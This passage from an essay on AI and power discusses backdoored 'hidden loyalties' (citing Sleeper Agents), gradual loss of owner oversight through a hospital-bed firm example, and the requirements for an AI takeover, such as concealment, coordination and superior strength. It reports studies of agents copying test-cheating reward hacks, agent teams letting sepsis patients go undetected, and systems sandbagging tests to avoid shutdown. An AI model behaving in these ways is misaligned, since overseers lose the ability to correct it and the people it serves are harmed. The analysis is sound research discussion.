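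All three are loosely forms of owner control because the AI does what a person wants, though with a hidden loyalty that person isn't the owner. For example, an army could own all its robots and discover only on the day of a coup that they obey an engineer.

Some evidence suggests that such a loyalty could survive testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. The researchers had trained it deliberately and knew what would trigger it, so the experiment doesn't show how easily someone could hide a more complicated loyalty from colleagues who were looking for one.

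Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to make rules against helping anyone seize power, and to apply them to their own executives and to heads of government. They also want outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several independent parties to have access to the best systems. They think governments should define what they may lawfully use AI for, supervise the companies, and buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

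These precautions are sensible, but an owner doesn't fully control an AI system that refuses illegal orders. If engineers write the rule too broadly, the system might also refuse a lawful order to shut down. A president planning a coup is unlikely to enforce the rules against it, so the safeguards would have to be in place well before anybody wanted to break them.

### The case that competition and law will hold

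Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change work gradually. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes three steps: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and reorganising work around those products. With electricity, reorganising work took decades, because factories had to change their layout and working habits before they benefited much from electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would give courts, regulators and voters time to respond. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

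American output per hour has grown at an ordinary rate even though AI agents have improved very quickly, which fits this view. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, is also confident that most displaced workers will find other jobs. It considers a collapse in wages highly unlikely and advises governments not to redesign their taxes around one.

Supervising machines may be a less secure job than it sounds. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) agree that people's capacity to check machines' work will limit the economy, because people's time is scarce and machine output isn't. But they warn that people learn to check work by first doing it. If AI takes the junior jobs, fewer people will become experts, and the remaining experts will train their own replacements whenever they write down what they know. Companies may also find it profitable to skip the checking.

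Open-weight models are another reason to doubt that a few owners could keep AI to themselves. Once a developer publishes a trained model, anyone can download it and nobody can take it back. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting such models in the name of safety would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies. Drago and Laine offer some historical support, describing how scarce bronze weapons favoured a small warrior elite and how power later spread when iron let whole armies arm themselves.

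A downloaded model still needs computers to run on, so the owner of a data centre can run far more copies than somebody with one machine. A rival model that arrives six months late can still keep down the price of accounting software, but it could be too late to stop a group that needed only a few weeks to seize power. Competition and open models are therefore a good defence against one company owning everything, but a weaker one against a coup. Neither gives people an income if nobody wants their work, and providing one would be up to governments.

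Governments can tax and regulate AI companies today. They control the courts, the power lines and the land that data centres stand on, and most of their voters still work. But they may not act before voters lose the leverage that comes from working.

### What to watch

Wages adjusted for inflation, and the labour share after removing depreciation and taxes, would be better evidence than the headline figure. If both fell for several years while output grew quickly and unemployed people failed to find new work, that would be strong evidence against ITIF's view. If AI did most office work and people still moved into new jobs at similar pay, Trammell and Patel's elasticity would look too high. Trammell's forecast depends on capital becoming self-replicating, and he discusses how to measure whether this is happening in an interview with Forethought.

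Drago and Laine treat a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies as a warning sign. That share averaged 11.5% across OECD countries in 2022. If it rose towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would depend more on AI companies than on citizens. How they spent the money would matter even more. If a government collected most of its revenue from AI companies and kept improving its schools, that would be strong evidence against the curse.

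Evidence about coups is harder to get, because a well-hidden loyalty in an AI system leaves no trace until somebody uses it. Outsiders can more easily check the safeguards, including whether AI companies let independent auditors examine how they train their models, whether armed forces rely on a single supplier, and how many people could still refuse an order to shoot.

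## How control could pass from owners to machines

An owner can lose control of an AI system that has never disobeyed an order. The owner may still have the legal title, the password and the off switch, but using them can become so expensive that nobody does. The owner may therefore lose the ability to correct the system before anything is wrong with its goals.

### What an owner can see, reward and undo

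An owner who delegates work to a faster and better-informed agent still has to notice what it does, reward good results and undo bad ones. All of this gets harder as the agent takes on more work.

A purchasing manager who can check 200 orders a month can review all of an AI agent's orders if it places 200 a month, but only 1% if it places 20,000. If 20 of those 20,000 orders are bad for the firm, a random check of 200 has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^20). If she recognises only half of the bad orders she looks at, her chance of catching at least one falls to about 10%. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI labour in general to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. A second AI system could check the first, but somebody would have to supervise the second system too.

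A manager can reward only what she can measure. She may see that costs fell by 4% but not that the new supplier is likely to go bankrupt next winter. She can cancel a bad order the same day, but she can't easily bring back a purchasing department whose staff have found other jobs. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, so there may be few replacements to hire.

Trust also weakens supervision. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers affect how quickly this happens. A check before launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but an answer can do more harm once the user starts following the system without question. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, points out that deference isn't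 always a problem. Someone who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, usually gets what they wanted.

Testing an AI system may help its owners less than they hope. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers owners who would halt any system that proved highly capable. A capable system that aimed to keep running would then have a reason to do badly on the test, even if it had no aim of harming its owners. If they caught it hiding its abilities, they still wouldn't know whether it was misaligned.

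### A firm that delegates

Suppose a firm that makes hospital beds and earns $3 million a year buys an AI agent to handle purchasing. The agent compares suppliers and places orders, while the six people who used to do this move to other jobs at the firm. If something looks wrong, the finance director can cancel the agent's card in the morning and have the old buyers phoning suppliers by noon.

Costs fall, so two years later the firm lets the agent hire staff and set their shifts. The old buyers have left, and several of the newer managers got their jobs through the agent and learned the work from its instructions. The directors can still switch it off, but they would have to recruit people and work out from the agent's notes why the firm has its current contracts.

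By the sixth year, rival firms' agents change prices every hour, and the directors let their own agent decide which beds to make, which factory to close and how much to borrow. It negotiates mainly with other agents. The board votes on every plan after reading a summary the agent wrote, and nobody but the agent knows the business well enough to run it.

| The agent handles | Who could stop it | Cost of stopping it | How sure the directors would have to be |
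|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing** | The finance director, the same day | $100,000 in delays and worse prices | 0.5% |
| **Hiring as well** | The directors, over several months | $2 million for recruitment and lost output | 10% |
| **Strategy as well** | The board, or a lender or court at the risk of closing the firm | $15 million, or five years' profit | 75% |

The last column assumes that the directors suspect the agent is about to do $20 million of damage. Stopping it is worthwhile if the probability of that damage times $20 million exceeds the cost of stopping it. Because that cost is highest in the sixth year, the directors need the strongest evidence then, when they are least able to collect any. The amounts are invented, but the cost of stopping an agent would rise in this way at any firm that gets rid of the people who could replace it.

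The agent breaks no rules in this story, and for most of the six years its owners are in control and profit from it. Control passes to the agent if its goal diverges from the owners' and the directors can't afford to correct it. For example, it might pursue reported profits and neglect the safety of the beds. The directors could have kept down the cost of stopping the agent by employing a few buyers and running the firm without it for one week each quarter. But that costs money every year, and a rival that doesn't do it can sell its beds for less.

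### How a whole society could do the same

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this sort of competition could remove human influence from society as a whole. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought, a dependence that AI could end.

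Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that don't. Employers also have to follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, while they face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Consumer spending is now about 70% of American GDP, but as people earned less, they would have less say in what businesses produce. Eventually, most economic activity might consist of machines producing things for other machines.

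Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. This safeguard would no longer hold if AI systems could pass ideas to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give a harmless early example, a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

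Like Drago and Laine, they argue that governments treat people better when they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. They add that officials and judges now use their own judgement in applying the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, people might need AI to understand those laws. Citizens could still vote but would have trouble telling what their votes had changed.

We may not be able to rely on one of these systems to keep the others in check. If the state replaced lost wages with a monthly payment, for example, it would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

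People might stay rich and comfortable while their share of wealth and influence shrank towards nothing, or machines might outbid them for land and energy until people couldn't afford food. Companies, governments and consumers could bring about either outcome by doing what suits them at the time, without any AI system rebelling.

Control could pass to machines even without competition. *The Veto Variable* argues that a single AI system that had to look after people's welfare, but lost something whenever they overruled it, could do best by leaving them formally in charge while they became unable to use their authority. The paper compares this to a power Alexis de Tocqueville described in the nineteenth century as "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", which kept people in permanent childhood.

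Handing over a lot of work to AI systems doesn't by itself permanently disempower people. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The bed firm hasn't reached that point, since its directors could still pay the $15 million.

### Would the owners let it happen?

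The most obvious objection is that machines don't own anything. If wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, points out that competition might push owners to stop checking on their AI systems but wouldn't push them to give those systems the profits. Governments could also tax anything the machines earned. The notes therefore predict that power will become concentrated among a few people and that most others will lose out.

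This argument is convincing about who gets the money but less convincing about who makes the decisions. In the sixth year, the bed firm's shareholders would receive every dividend but still be unable to change the firm's course cheaply. Owning most of the wealth also doesn't guarantee keeping it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about English landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

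Another objection is that aligned AI systems would warn their owners. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would have to agree to slow down, and their AI advisers would truthfully tell all of them what was coming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that, if engineers solve alignment, everybody losing power is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing it or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

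Warnings help only if people are willing and able to act on them, and the same notes describe how they might fail. Customers may prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies would sell more of those systems. People who used more truthful systems would warn everyone else, who would take the warnings as insults. Even a board that believed its agent's warning might decide that $15 million was too much to pay.

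People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, as though society would slide into disaster without serious opposition. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also stresses that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The state laws against AI personhood show that legislators can act before a problem is large. But requiring human oversight reduces the gains from AI, and the more it reduces them, the more companies will try to get round the rules. A country that adopted strict rules when others did not could fall behind its rivals.

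It seems more likely that most people would lose influence to a few owners than that those owners would also lose it to their machines. But the first could lead to the second, because the few owners would have far more machines to supervise than owners do today and fewer employees who could tell them when something was wrong.

### What a sudden takeover would need

In a sudden takeover, misaligned AI systems seize power before anyone can respond. (An AI-enabled coup could be just as quick but would leave a person in charge.) This would need several things that the gradual path doesn't:

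- Ambitious goals. The systems want something large or lasting enough to make seizing power worth the risk.
- Concealment. They hide those goals in training and testing until an attempt is likely to work.
- Coordination. Many copies, or different systems, act together without their owners noticing.
- Superior strength. They can defeat people and also any AI systems that are still on people's side.
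- Independence. They can keep the power stations and chip factories running afterwards, or make people run them.

Control could pass to machines gradually only if AI is cheap and good at most jobs, cautious owners lose out to competitors, and nobody reverses course for many years. The slow pace makes this less likely, because people would see some of the damage while they could still repair it.

The two paths could also combine, because a takeover is easier if people have already handed over power. If the bed firm's agent had been hiding a goal of its own, by the sixth year it would already control the firm's money, staff and contracts.

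### What groups of AI systems do

Researchers published two sets of experiments on groups of agents in November 2026. The behavior they found looks more like bad office habits than a conspiracy.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could pass this test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, but they could report the fault instead. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

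An AI reviewer caught nearly all the cheats, approving only one of 172, but 34% of the agents who then saw the record still cheated. They may have taken a teammate's cheat as permission, or copied it because it was the only example that passed the test. The agents often gave the cheat's acceptance as their reason. When only the label was changed, by adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which supports their explanation. Copying was still common, so the method itself probably mattered too.

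Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% where honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

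Some of the study's details are reassuring for owners. Most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat disappeared when a fresh agent took over a new problem with only the previous agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the behaviour isn't common to all models. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem, the study can't show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

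Teams can also do harm when no member cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In the exercise, every patient whose sepsis the program missed died. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average was at least $1,445 per patient.

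A single agent tended to give more weight to saving patients, while a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, more often saved money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The same model's team did only three points worse than the single agent when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. An owner therefore can't predict a team's behavior from that of one agent, or even from the same team's behavior on another task.

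The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been that no agent treated the whole program as its responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

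The two studies show that a group of agents can go wrong in ways that a test of one agent wouldn't reveal, and that an owner can make this less likely by deciding who is responsible and what stays in the shared record. Neither study found agents working together against their owner.

### Does machine power make people powerless?

Machines can gain power without people losing it. Tarsney illustrates this with an example of friends ordering pizza, and Bales explains it by distinguishing two kinds of power. Domination, or illegitimate power over others, always takes something from its victims, but the ability to do things can grow for everyone at once. The theory that AI systems will seek power is mainly about that ability, so it doesn't directly imply that people will have less.

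Bales describes two kinds of loss besides domination. Incapacitation means people can no longer build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. These don't have to occur together. If people kept the Earth and AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, people could live very well but have almost no say in the future as a whole.

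How much people lose depends largely on how ambitious the machines' goals are, since an agent with a small, short task has little use for the world's resources. Bales acknowledges that many systems with modest goals could together have the same effect as one with an unlimited goal, but leaves it aside. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this possibility.

Matthew Barnett, who expects wages to collapse eventually, argues that a decline in human influence could be peaceful and even good. He uses the same example of the aristocrats as Millidge but draws a more hopeful conclusion. As a class they lost control of the country, but many invested in industry and lived better than their grandparents had. People could similarly live off their property, as pensioners do, while machines ran most of the world. Barnett also argues on moral grounds that we let children grow up, become independent and gain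 power over our future. If AI systems had minds as rich as ours, he doesn't think their not being biological would be a good reason to refuse them the same freedom, though he accepts that there are practical reasons to grant it cautiously.

The aristocrats had land, but the poorer half of American households own hardly any stock. If Barnett is right about wages, these people would need a large transfer of wealth to live like pensioners. His definition of a peaceful transition excludes one that leaves people destitute, but that doesn't make destitution less likely.

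Mohseni offers a more general reply in the form of a bargaining model. If an AI system doesn't care about people at all, it will leave them better off than they were before AI only if

*x* < 1 − θ + γ

Here *x* is the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before. θ is the fraction of its output that the AI system could still produce without them. γ is the damage they could do to it if bargaining failed, also as a fraction of its output. Suppose people need 5% of resources. If the system would lose 10% of its output without them, it does better by giving them that 5% than by going without them. If it would lose only 3%, giving them 5% is better for it only if they could also do damage equal to more than 2% of its output.

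The model assumes that θ will rise as AI improves, which Mohseni doesn't try to prove. Mohseni also concedes that people would lose nothing if the machines could get all they wanted without touching what people have. Barnett would rely on law to protect people's property. Mohseni answers that once people have no leverage, something else has to enforce the law, either another AI system or a restraint built into the first one. People would then depend on whether the enforcer cared about them.

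The model also applies to owners. If only one company can make the chips that AI systems need, it has the leverage, and everyone else depends on how it treats them. When many groups compete to supply the same thing, none of them can demand much for it.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) objects to depending on someone else's kindness. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody can interfere in their choices without having to consider their interests, even if that never happens. People could not look a superintelligence in the eye without fear or flattery, as free citizens can with one another, and they would have good reason to keep it happy. Even a guarantee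 that it would never want to harm them wouldn't be enough for Sparrow, because it still could. He concludes that researchers should stop work that might lead to such a system.

Sparrow's standard is very strict. Under it, people are unfree whether they are ruled by a tyrant or by a machine that cures their illnesses and leaves them alone, though nearly everyone would prefer the machine. But the standard applies equally to machines and people in charge. An owner whose obedient AI systems could overrule every court and parliament would be everybody else's master, however generous. Pettit allows that power can be compatible with freedom if the people under it can challenge its decisions and, if necessary, remove it. The bed firm's directors had that kind of check on their agent in the first year, when any one of them could quickly cancel its card.
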